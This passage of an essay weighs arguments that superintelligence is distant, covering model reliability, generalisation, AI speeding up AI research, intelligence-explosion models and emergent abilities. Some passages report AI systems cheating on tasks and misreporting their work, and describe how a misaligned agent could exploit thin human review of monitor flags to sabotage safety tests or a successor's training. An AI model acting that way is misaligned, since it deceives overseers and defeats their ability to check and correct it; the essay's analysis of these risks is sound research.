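In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) tested 18 models on 544 easy prompts, grouped into families of four close variants. In one prompt, the model is shown a picture of coffee mugs and has to count those in front that have no steam rising from them. The top five models answered 96 to 98 percent of prompts correctly on a single try, and 100 percent when one success in several attempts was enough. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated attempts and across the variants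 in a family, they averaged 85.8 percent, and the best reached 92.4 percent. The weakest of the 18 models scored 80 percentage points lower on this consistency measure than when one success was enough.

The strict score is good evidence that the condition is unmet. The perfect lenient score suggests that the best models have the ability but use it inconsistently, which is easier to fix than a missing ability. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of wrong answers, and letting models reason for longer helped much less with visual perception than with text. These results fit LeCun's complaint better than the general claim that models are unreliable.

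The 3 percent figure overstates how often models fail on ordinary easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only starting prompts that at least one of five models had got wrong in May or June 2026. They also looked for failures that would seem absurd to people. Both choices are sensible for finding weak spots.

People are unreliable too. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) tested people and 46 language models on everyday reasoning and found that they made many of the same mistakes. People who got a question wrong tended to get it wrong again the second time, so their errors were not just lapses of attention. On SimpleBench, a set of over 200 trick and common-sense questions, nine people averaged 83.7 percent and Anthropic's Claude Fable scored 81.9 percent. The SimpleBench team has since struck out its statement that people outperform every tested model.

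LeCun has a more theoretical argument that unreliability is built in. Language models are autoregressive, meaning that they produce each token from the ones before it, so an early mistake can spoil everything after it. Goldfeder and colleagues say that the errors grow exponentially with length, citing a lecture in which LeCun gave this formula:

> P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

Here *e* is the chance of a fatal error at each token and *n* is the number of tokens. If *e* is one in a thousand, a 1,000-token answer has a 37 percent chance of being correct, and a 10,000-token answer has a chance of about 1 in 22,000.

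LeCun's formula holds only if errors are independent and never corrected. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used the company's models to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis, an extension of a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that the proof runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step, so this was a very long programming task as well as a mathematical one. By the formula, even a one-in-a-million chance of error per line would have left the proof with less than one chance in ten million of being right. But the checker rejects a faulty step and the model can try again, so errors need not accumulate.

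A superintelligence would need to be reliable at whatever it was doing, and so would an AI that tried to take power, since it might get few second chances. But neither would need to be reliable at everything people find easy. Repeated attempts can make up for much of an AI's inconsistency when it can check its work, but the errors LeCun's formula describes are a real obstacle when it can't.

### Generalising beyond the training data

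Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued since the 1990s that neural networks do well on cases like those they trained on and badly on others. He proposes combining them with symbolic programs, which follow explicit rules. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Case and Danger, describes a small experiment that gives this proposal some support. They wrote a program without a neural network for ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles that each require working out a new rule from a few examples. It solved 13 percent of the public puzzles at a tiny fraction of the usual cost. Combined with the neural system that had won the previous year's contest, it scored 31.5 percent on the contest's leaderboard, and Case and Danger conclude that the two together do better than either alone. The contest limits the hardware that entrants can use, so this is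 poor evidence about the largest models.

The mathematics of 2026 is a harder test for Marcus's view, because nobody could have copied a proof of the Riemann hypothesis from the training data. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, calls the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but denies that it shows AGI has arrived. Alpöge, an exceptional mathematician, guided the work for months, and Marcus thinks current AI could not have done it alone. Marcus adds that the proof is 250,000 pages long and that nobody has yet drawn general lessons from it.

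Marcus is right that this was joint work, but it is less clear how much expert guidance such results need. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) also describes a 16-year-old who solved combinatorial conjectures with an AI pipeline on her laptop, though it reports that people still set the agenda and supply the first strategies. Needing guidance is also different from being unable to go beyond the training data, and the proof is strong evidence that models, with help, can go well beyond it.

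Results of this kind do not refute a sceptical argument by the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman. Klainerman (2026) made it in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, written in October after OpenAI had announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and released hundreds of other manuscripts. Klainerman argues that famous open problems suit AI because people have already formulated the question, developed the concepts and built up methods to combine, whereas the great advances in science changed the framework itself. Training reduces a loss function, a measure of how far the model is from a stated goal, and Klainerman asks "What is the loss function" for discovering calculus, evolution or quantum mechanics.

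He illustrates the distinction with an example from algebra. Niels Abel proved that no general formula of the usual kind solves equations of the fifth degree. Évariste Galois then explained why, by relating each equation to the symmetries of its solutions. Mathematicians have largely forgotten Abel's proof, but Galois's idea transformed algebra. Klainerman grants that AI may come to produce many proofs like Abel's but doubts that it will produce theories like Galois's. One of his reasons is that AI learns from texts that record finished ideas and leave out the thinking that led to them. Another is that human thought draws on bodily experiences such as hunger, pain and fear.

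IT之家 reports that Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind similarly thinks language models lack the creative leap and would need to run simulations in virtual environments to gain physical intuition. By contrast, Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, predicts that within a few years AI will be superhuman at mathematics, including at proposing conjectures and insightful definitions. Klainerman, who reports this prediction, calls it irresponsible.

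Evolution offers an answer to the question about loss functions that Klainerman does not consider. It selected for survival and reproduction, yet the brains it produced invented calculus, so a process can produce abilities that are not part of its goal. Klainerman could reply that minds are more than the product of such a process, and does suggest that reality extends beyond the physical world and that the mind explores this larger part. The argument supports "never" only for readers who share that view. Otherwise, it shows only that nobody has yet demonstrated the ability, and that solving problems people have already posed is weak evidence of it.

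By definition, a system that can't invent concepts isn't superintelligent, because the best humans can. But an AI that beats every expert at questions people have already formulated could design a pathogen or run a cyberattack without founding a new branch of mathematics. A reader who accepts Klainerman's argument should therefore move some of the estimated risk from superintelligence to less capable AI instead of discounting all of it.

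### Progress where nothing checks the answer

A program can test whether a mathematical proof is valid or whether code runs as it should, so developers can let a model make millions of attempts and reward the ones that succeed. Most other work, such as choosing a good foreign policy or a promising research question, has no such test. Dupoux and colleagues list the need for a precise reward, which natural settings rarely provide, among the known limits of learning by trial and error. Critics infer that rapid progress in mathematics won't carry over to such work.

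Developers can use a second model as the judge, but the judge's accuracy then limits the training. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) tested leading models as graders of real students' mathematical reasoning. No model matched the experts' exact mark more than 38 percent of the time. Exact agreement is a strict standard, since being one mark out counts as a miss, but human graders using the same marking scheme deviated much less. The models tended to be lenient, giving credit for reasoning that wasn't there and overlooking gaps in the logic. A model trained against such a judge could learn to write arguments that only look complete. This problem arises even in mathematics when the task is to judge an explanation instead of checking a formal proof.

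The evidence against this condition is weaker than the evidence against the others. The results in VentureBeat's November 2026 survey include a candidate framework for a quantum theory of gravity and a proposed definition of the Standard Model of particle physics on a lattice, so models can help with work of this type. But no program can determine whether the framework describes nature. Habits that a model learns on checkable problems, such as looking for its own mistakes, may also help it on problems that can't be checked this way. The 2026 proofs can't show how much the habits help there, because a computer could check those proofs.

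Of the five conditions, this one gives the best reason to lower the estimated chance that superintelligence arrives. Strategy, persuasion and scientific judgement make up a large part of what the best humans do, and nobody has shown that current training improves these skills nearly as fast as it improves mathematics. The condition gives a weaker reason to lower the estimated risk from less capable AI, because several dangerous skills come with quick feedback. An intruder knows at once whether a password worked, and a fraudster soon knows whether the money arrived.

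### Whether "current architecture" is still one thing

Anyone who argues that an architecture can't do something has to specify the architecture. LeCun's calculation about text applies to a model trained only on text, and his formula applies to a model that never checks its output. Developers have moved on from both kinds of model. They train models to reason at length before answering, give them tools and stored notes, and have them work in teams. Klainerman reports that as many as 10,000 agents worked on the Navier–Stokes problem. A limit on what one model can do in a single answer doesn't necessarily apply to such a system.

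Some additions are close to what the critics asked for. A language model that writes Lean code for a checker combines a neural network with a symbolic program, which is roughly what Marcus proposed. Goldfeder and colleagues, who want several specialised modules instead of one architecture for everything, note that some large models already route each query to specialised parts of the network.

Even a model's architecture may change while it trains. doubleAI's *Can LLMs redesign themselves as they train?* (2026) describes putting an AI agent inside a training run, where the agent found what the network was failing to learn and changed the data, the objective, the update rule or the architecture. One of the test cases was nanochat, a small language model. The next section discusses how far AI can improve AI in this way.

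A critic can answer that the system with tools and notes is still built on a network that predicts tokens, and that if the network misunderstands physical causes, 10,000 copies will share the misunderstanding. That is a fair reply about the physical world, where extra reasoning has so far done little to fix the visual errors that Kelly and colleagues found. The reply is weaker on reliability, because a checker outside the network can catch the network's mistakes.

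Scaling alone may well not produce superintelligence, but that justifies little discount by itself, because developers are not relying on scaling alone. To justify a larger discount, someone would have to argue that language models will still fall short with everything developers add to them, and that nobody will replace them in time. Little of the evidence from 2025 and 2026 is relevant to a claim that broad. LeCun's views give little support to the idea that nobody will replace language models in time, since he left Meta to build a replacement.

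## Checking whether AI can improve AI

AI that could do AI research might itself bring about the other missing conditions for superintelligence. Most scenarios in which superintelligence arrives within a few years depend on AI doing this research, so showing that recursive self-improvement is far off would be a good argument against them. In late 2025, it was reasonable to believe that it was far off.

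### El Louadi's case in 2025

In November 2025, El Louadi gave four reasons for thinking that there was no sign of self-improving AI. No system had kept improving itself, and experiments in self-improvement produced modest gains for a cycle or two and then levelled off. People had come up with every major advance since 2023, and even when models trained by competing against themselves, people chose the goal and the range of options. Scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the data and computing power used to train it, were smooth across more than six orders of magnitude, with no bend to suggest that AI had begun to speed up its own development.

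El Louadi's remaining reason was that progress was becoming more expensive. Between about 2020 and 2025, annual research spending rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 16.1 points to 3.6. El Louadi argued that if AI were automating its own improvement, each gain should take less effort than the one before.

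The MMLU figures prove little because scores can't exceed 100 percent and leading models were already close to 90, so the gains had to shrink however fast AI was improving. The smooth curve is also flawed. El Louadi calculated it from the growth of computing power and an older scaling law instead of plotting measured performance, so it can't reflect the discovery of better algorithms.

The best score on an index of many AI benchmarks, compiled by the research group Epoch AI, grew almost twice as fast over the latest two years as over the two before, with the acceleration starting in April 2024. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found a similar acceleration in three of four measures. Those three mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. These findings refute the claim that progress had not accelerated, but they don't show that AI caused the acceleration,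 because it roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which people invented.

El Louadi also concluded that people buy progress with ever larger amounts of computing power. But better software has also contributed a great deal. A paper led from the research institute GovAI, with co-authors from OpenAI and Anthropic, cites estimates that software improvements alone halve the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability about every four and a half months (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*). That weakens El Louadi's conclusion about cost, though it doesn't show that AI is improving itself, because people can find better algorithms too.

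The claims about autonomy and who has the ideas have held up better, although AI now does far more of the work than it did when El Louadi wrote.

### From writing code to closing the loop

"AI is improving AI" can mean several things, and the evidence is much better for some of them than for others.

| What AI would have to do | How far it had got by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Write the code | It writes most of the code at leading companies |
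| Run experiments | It completes many research tasks that take an expert hours or days, but fails at some |
| Choose research directions | It often picks good next steps, while people still choose the problems |
| Close the loop without people | Nobody has shown this for a leading model |

The figures for code are the most impressive, but they are also the least informative. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety group Apollo Research, states that by November 2026 Claude was writing more than 90 percent of the code added to Anthropic's codebase. Anthropic's staff were also adding eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, points out that this doesn't mean eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the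 job. Kwa calculates that if the new code is as good as the old, coding agents have more than doubled what a researcher gets done, though some of Kwa's colleagues disagree.

Chan and colleagues give a good summary of the experiments. In 2023, AI could do only research tasks that take a person seconds, but the best systems now finish tasks that take experts hours to days. One automated pipeline generated research ideas, tested them and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a conference workshop, where standards can be laxer than at the main conference. However, AI systems cheat on tasks and misreport their work, and GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve.

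There is less evidence that AI can choose research directions well. Anthropic showed its models real research sessions and asked for the next step. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports scores of 51 percent in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. But BeInCrypto's *Anthropic Admits AI Is Learning to Build Better AI Faster Than Expected* explains that Anthropic picked sessions in which the researcher was about to take a wrong turn. It is much easier to beat a person when they are making a mistake than to beat them on average. Anthropic also cautioned that Claude had not shown the taste to choose which problems matter most.

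Pistillo and colleagues describe a later Anthropic project in which agents designed every experiment and a person's only meaningful contribution was setting the direction. People at the leading companies still decide whether to begin a costly training run or release a model. In a smaller loop, the model in Liu's experiment edited its own weights, but a person supplied the graded answers. None of these results is the kind of new architecture El Louadi had in mind, so that part of the 2025 argument still holds.

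People have stepped back from checking the work faster than from any other task. Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and people read about 50 of them. Pistillo and colleagues argue that a misaligned agent could use this gap to sabotage safety tests or its successor's training, even before any intelligence explosion. Someone who lowers an estimate because the loop of AI improving AI is not yet closed should therefore also ask whether the same evidence suggests a higher risk from less capable AI.

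### A simple equation for the feedback loop

Suppose AI does eventually take over the research. Whether progress then explodes depends on a race between two effects. Better AI amounts to more and faster researchers, but each improvement is harder to find than the last. Economists describe the race with an equation like this one:

> growth rate of S = E^λ · S^(−β)

*S* is the quality of AI software and *E* is research effort. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as software improves. If β = 1 and the number of researchers is fixed, each doubling of *S* halves its growth rate.

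When people do the research, *E* grows only as fast as companies can hire. If AI does it, *E* can grow in step with *S*, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Replacing *E* with *S* gives a growth rate of S^(λ−β). Progress speeds up if λ/β is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. Suppose that β is 1 and the first doubling takes twelve months:

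| Doubling of software quality | λ = 0.7 | λ = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 14.8 | 10.4 |
| Third | 18.2 | 9.1 |
| Fourth | 22.4 | 7.9 |
| Fifth | 27.6 | 6.9 |
| All five | 95 months | 46 months |

With λ = 0.7, keeping the pace steady would take about 2.7 times as much effort after each doubling, but the improved AI supplies only twice as much. With λ = 1.2, it would take about 1.8 times as much, which is less than the improved AI supplies. Ideas get harder to find at the same rate in both cases, so we would expect rising research costs like those El Louadi reports before either an explosion or a fizzle.

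The right-hand column shouldn't be taken too literally, because if each doubling keeps taking 87 percent as long as the last, the equation gives infinitely many doublings in under eight years, which is impossible. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord shows that growth can head for infinity at a fixed date only if the time for one trip around the loop shrinks rapidly towards zero. A large training run can take three months or more. Developers can improve a model after training without starting again, but they can't shorten every step at will. Ord also describes growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite, which would still leave people very little time to react.

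Several researchers have tried to measure λ/β from the history of AI. Chan and colleagues rely on work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who found central values between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. Averaging the three gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. If software now doubles in efficiency every four and a half months and AI takes over all the research, progress would be ten times faster after about 17 months. But the range of plausible values extends well below 1 for two of the three areas, and an estimate from computer chess has a central value of 0.83.

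The estimates could also all be too high, because they come from years when computing power was growing quickly, and some gains from more chips may have been counted as gains from better software. They could instead be too low, because most leave out improvements made after a model's main training.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) splits the condition into two parts. AI has to become able to do a growing share of research tasks, and it has to do more work per unit of computing power. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress. A fixed stock of chips has to be spread over more tasks if only the range of tasks grows. Each part has a threshold of 1. Tadepalli's central estimate for the range of tasks is 3.45, well above the threshold, but the estimate for efficiency is 1.07, with a 95 percent interval from 0.45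 to 2.52.

Both conditions held in 49 percent of Tadepalli's simulations. Tadepalli warns against reading this as a 49 percent chance of an explosion, because the data are noisy and describe the past. The most useful thing to learn would be how fast efficiency is improving, since published figures differ by a factor of ten. For now, these data don't justify confidence that the loop will either fizzle or explode.

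### Whether experiments run short of computing power

The equation treats all effort as thinking. But AI researchers also have to test their ideas, and tests need chips. A company that suddenly had a million AI researchers could have far more ideas than it could test. Tadepalli's two conditions don't account for this problem.

A common way to include it is to multiply the two inputs together:

> software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for research)^0.45

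If the chips stay the same, ten times as much labour makes progress only about 3.5 times faster. Including this limit in the feedback loop can reverse the result. Each doubling of software quality then multiplies total effort by 1.46 instead of 2, so λ = 1.2 behaves like λ = 0.66, and progress slows down.

The multiplication formula may still overstate the benefit of extra labour, because it assumes that more labour always helps a little, however scarce the chips are. If every experiment needs a fixed amount of labour and chips, labour beyond what the available chips can support is useless. According to Tadepalli, estimates of how well labour and chips can replace each other range from hardly at all to quite easily.

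The main reply is that better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips can run more of them. Whether that solves the problem depends on how large the experiments have to be. If researchers can learn what works from small models, they can run more useful experiments as software improves, and the limit on chips matters less. If the experiments have to keep up with the largest training runs, better software makes both more efficient in the same proportion, so the company can't run any more useful experiments than before. Chan and colleagues report that in this second case, the limited data from an analysis by Whitfill and Cheryl Wu rule out an explosion from software alone.

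Researchers already predict how large models will perform from much smaller ones. AI researchers might also find better ways to extrapolate, or improvements that need no experiments. But the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, improves performance much more in large training runs than in small ones, so a lab that tested it only at small scale might have passed it over. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed and say that only more data can settle the question.

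World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* cites an estimate that the total stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022. A shortage of chips is therefore a better argument against a sudden explosion from software alone than against several years of unusually fast progress. Critics who make this argument can watch how much of its computing power a company uses for experiments and whether adding AI researchers still helps.

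### How much faster research has become

Sceptics often cite a randomised trial that METR ran in the first half of 2025. Experienced open-source developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. Tasks took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent).

METR began a larger trial with newer tools that August. Ten developers from the first trial finished tasks in 18 percent less time when they could use AI, and 47 new recruits took 4 percent less time, but both confidence intervals include no effect. METR (2026) explains why the trial went wrong. Many developers would no longer agree to do half their work without AI, and between 30 and 50 percent of participants held back some tasks to avoid having to do them without it. One participant finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Others ran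 several agents at once and couldn't say how long each task had taken.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made recruitment harder. METR thinks the true time saving is larger than the measured one, but can't say by how much. The 2025 result still holds for the tools of early 2025, but it is poor evidence about what AI does for researchers in late 2026.

Companies have since published their own measurements. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude did 26 percent of the company's research and development work in August with only high-level supervision, up from under 1 percent in February. According to Tadepalli, Anthropic divided the work into 378 categories, weighted each by the staff time it takes, and had its own models rate how far AI had automated it. The company published the totals without the list of tasks, so outsiders can't check the results.

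Even if the 26 percent figure is accurate, it doesn't mean that the work goes 26 percent faster. If Claude did its share instantly and gave no help with the rest, the whole job would take 74 percent as long, so it would go about 1.35 times as fast. But Claude does help with the rest. Anthropic estimates that AI, under close human direction, does at least large chunks of the work in more than 90 percent of what the company does. The 26 percent figure shows that delegation is spreading quickly, but the effect on the pace of research needs to be measured separately.

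Other companies' figures have the same limit. Chan and colleagues note that Google reports using AI in almost all its coding, technical design and search for research ideas, though how much varies by task. According to Pistillo and colleagues, by November 2026 OpenAI's researchers were using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every workday of their own. An agent's workday may produce much less than a person's, so we can't calculate a speed-up from that ratio either.

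The most thorough outside check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent eleven weeks on it, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data on benchmarks, staffing and computing power. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) sets out the results. METR concluded that Anthropic had been improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the nineteen months before (a factor of 1.9 on the main index, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8).

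Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may be of little use for judging messier work. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Readers therefore have to take part of the conclusion on trust, though METR accepted no payment.

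METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Its researchers were confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain it. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that a company whose researchers had become faster would have good reason to give them more chips for experiments too. Allowing for these chips, Tadepalli puts AI's share below half. This matters for forecasts because a speed-up that depends on buying more chips can't compound as quickly as one that comes from software alone.

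One way to check METR's finding is to estimate how much faster researchers would have to be working. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons that because algorithms are only one source of progress, they would have to improve two to three times as fast as before to double the overall pace. If labour and experiments matter equally, labour would have to speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. Cotra then raises the figure to about ten, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner.

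Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times, which fits. But in an earlier review, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's staff surveys for their small samples and framing, and noted that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get. The required speed-up is uncertain too. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that a factor of five would double progress, and disputes an Anthropic estimate that implied about forty. Since the figures range so widely, the match between ten and twelve is weak support.

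Anthropic's public statement was more cautious than METR's. In its August report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic called it plausible in the private version that it had already passed that factor, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either figure.

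These measurements make it likely that AI was speeding up AI research at one leading company by late 2026, though nobody can yet say precisely by how much. That is a real change since El Louadi wrote, but it is not yet an intelligence explosion. Chan and colleagues judge that the gains had not reached the level at which progress would keep accelerating without more people or chips, but that newer systems were probably approaching it. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from continuing over the next year.

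A doubled pace would matter even if the feedback loop never became self-sustaining. Its effect on a risk estimate depends on how far away the forecaster thinks superintelligence is. If it was twenty years away at the old pace, a lasting doubling moves it from 2046 to 2036. Both dates fall well before the forecast period ends in 2100, so the chance of arrival by then hardly changes, although there is less time to prepare. If it was a hundred years away, the doubling moves it from 2126 to 2076, and a catastrophe that lay outside the forecast period now falls inside it. A lasting speed-up would therefore most change the estimates of critics who think the missing conditions are very hard to meet, so they need an argument that it will fade.

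## Judging how soon a missing condition could be met

Faster research brings every missing condition closer, but El Louadi argues that the conditions have been missing for a long time. Nobody has seen an intelligence explosion in the sixty years since Good described one, and El Louadi thinks this absence "demands a Bayesian update toward skepticism", meaning a change in probability that reflects the strength of new evidence. The long absence is evidence, but it justifies a much smaller change than El Louadi's wording suggests.

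### What sixty empty years are worth

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for cases like this. He imagined someone who knows only that the sun has risen every day so far and wants the probability that it will rise tomorrow. Laplace assumed that the chance is the same every day, and that before the first day every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. This gives:

> chance of success on the next trial = (successes so far + 1) / (trials so far + 2)

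If each of the sixty years counts as a failed trial, the chance of an intelligence explosion next year is 1 in 62, or about 1.6 percent. The chance of 25 more years without one is 61/62 × 62/63 × … × 85/86, which equals 61/86. That leaves a 29 percent chance of an explosion within 25 years. Over 75 years, roughly to the end of the century, the chance rises to 55 percent, so this calculation gives little support to scepticism.

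These figures are too high, because Laplace's rule starts from a 50 percent chance of success in the first year. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson 2021) applies the rule to AGI, defined as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. If the count starts in 1956, when AI became a research field, the rule implies that researchers had a 91 percent chance of building AGI within ten years, which is a better chance than ambitious research projects usually have.

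Davidson keeps the form of the rule but lets the starting chance vary. If the chance in the first year is 1 in *N*, then in Davidson's preferred version the chance after *n* empty years is 1 in (*N* + *n*). After sixty empty years, different starting points give these results:

| Chance in the first year | Chance next year | Within 25 years | Within 75 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 1.6% | 29% | 55% |
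| 1 in 100 | 0.6% | 14% | 32% |
| 1 in 300 | 0.3% | 6.5% | 17% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 2.3% | 6.6% |

Davidson prefers a starting chance between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, with 1 in 300 as the central figure. He bases this range on comparisons with other ambitious technologies and calls the arguments for it fairly weak.

The starting assumption affects the estimate far more than the sixty years without AGI do. Those years cut a starting yearly chance of 1 in 2, which Laplace's rule gives, by a factor of 31. They cut a starting chance of 1 in 300 by only a sixth, because someone who thought the job would take centuries already expected the first sixty years to pass without success. A very low probability today therefore has to come mainly from reasons to think the problem was extremely hard in the first place. Davidson concludes that the failure to build AGI so far is "not strong evidence" for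 a low probability. It is an even weaker reason to cut an estimate made in the 2020s, because whoever made it already knew that no intelligence explosion had happened.

Laplace's rule also treats all years alike, so 1970 counts for as much as 2026, even though computation became about a hundred billion times cheaper between 1956 and 2020. Davidson therefore also tried defining a trial as a 1 percent increase in total research effort or in the computing power behind the largest AI system. Counting calendar years gave a 4 percent chance of AGI by 2036, compared with 8 percent for research effort and 15 percent for computing power. The last two were higher partly because these inputs were growing so fast that many trials would fit into the following years. Davidson then combined the methods, allowed a 10 percent initial chance that AGI is impossible, and reached central estimates of 8 percent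 by 2036 and 20 percent by 2100.

It is also unrealistic to assume a constant chance of success per trial. If AGI needs several pieces in sequence, the chance of success is close to zero until the last pieces are within reach, so we learn very little from early failures. Davidson found that models with such sequences give similar answers after a few decades, because they don't specify how many pieces are still missing. He deliberately left out evidence about the missing pieces, so it has to come from elsewhere. His 2021 estimates are a starting point, to be revised in light of what AI can now do.

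### How steady progress can produce a jump

A capability jump is a gain that is much larger, or comes much sooner, than people expected from the earlier trend. It doesn't require a sudden increase in spending, computing power or research.

One cause is a threshold in the task. LeCun's formula for errors in long answers, which multiplies the reliability of every step together, applies to any task that a single mistake can ruin:

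| Reliability per step | Finishes a 50-step task | Finishes a 500-step task |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 8% | almost never |
| 99% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 99.9% | 95% | 61% |
| 99.99% | 99.5% | 95% |

The formula also implies that a modest improvement in accuracy per step can turn near-certain failure into probable success. Raising accuracy from 95 to 99 percent makes an AI nearly eight times as likely to finish a 50-step cyberattack. Each further tenfold cut in errors lets it complete tasks about ten times as long at the same success rate. Agents that correct their own mistakes can do better than these figures. Still, measuring individual steps could help forecasters anticipate a jump that they might miss if they counted only completed tasks.

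A new method can also cause a jump if it makes better use of existing computing power. Chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out intermediate steps before its answer, needed no new training, so developers could use it at once on models they had already built. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), models became sharply better at adding large numbers once people prompted them this way. A larger change came with o3, a model that OpenAI trained to reason at length. Epoch AI reports that o3 raised the best score on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, from 2 to 24 percent.

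A new method may show its full value only at large scale, as the transformer did. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) shows that chain-of-thought prompting beat ordinary prompting on mathematics problems only in models with around 100 billion weights. In one set of experiments, training models to follow instructions hurt the performance of smaller models, although other researchers soon made it work at smaller sizes.

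The third cause is AI that speeds up its own development, the feedback loop of the last section.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

El Louadi argues that smooth scaling laws leave no room for a sudden change. Researchers have debated this since 2022, when Wei and colleagues defined an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. In one case, a model with 6 billion weights got 1 percent of three-digit additions right, one with 13 billion got 8 percent, and one with 175 billion got 80 percent. Across these models, the average error at predicting text fell smoothly.

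A persistent failure can look like a sign that an idea is missing when the model is just too small. In the Word in Context test, a model has to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, did no better than chance when given a single example. Its developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be to blame, and proposed a model that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM, three times the size of GPT-3, later passed the test without that change. This is only one test, and other architectural limits may be real.

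In their 2023 reply, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that the jumps came from the scoring. More than 92 percent of the claimed cases in a large collection of tests used one of two all-or-nothing measures, an exact match with the right answer or a multiple-choice mark. When they rescored GPT-3's sums by how many digits were wrong, the same answers showed steady improvement. With more test questions, they also found that the smaller models were getting a few sums right all along. The arithmetic is the same as for the 50-step task, since a five-digit answer is correct only if all five digits are.

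Later work has not settled the dispute. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci argue in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) that counting wrong digits is a poor test of arithmetic, because an answer of 2,724 instead of 9,724 has only one wrong digit but is off by 7,000. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) followed models during training and found that their scores on two multiple-choice exams stayed flat until their prediction error fell below a certain level, then rose. The turning point remained under two measures that give partial credit.

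Berti and colleagues also describe two studies that may explain why both sides found evidence for their view. Zhao and colleagues trained between 200 and 250 small models at each size, differing only in their random starting points. Near the critical size, the models split into one group that had learned the task and another that had not, and the share that had learned it rose gradually with size. Sun and Wang analysed more than 5,700 models of many kinds and found no sharp jump on any of twelve benchmarks. So the average over many models can improve smoothly even though a developer who trains one very large model sees the ability appear suddenly.

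Some of this progress is predictable. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, used about 7,000 model versions to estimate the best score a model can reach with a given amount of training computation. Their estimates held up well for later models on four of six benchmarks. In mathematics, however, newer models kept scoring higher with the same amount of computation. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that forecasting performance on particular tasks remains difficult even with carefully chosen measures.

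Schaeffer and colleagues gave forecasters a useful, smoother quantity to track. But all-or-nothing scoring is often the right way to judge danger, because an attack that completes 49 of its 50 steps may do no damage. The harm a model can do may therefore increase suddenly even if its underlying skill improves gradually.

### Jumps in older technologies

*Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020), by the research group AI Impacts, looks for jumps in the history of technology and measures them in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. Reaching a new record of 800 would have taken 100 years at that rate but took only five, so the jump is 95 years.

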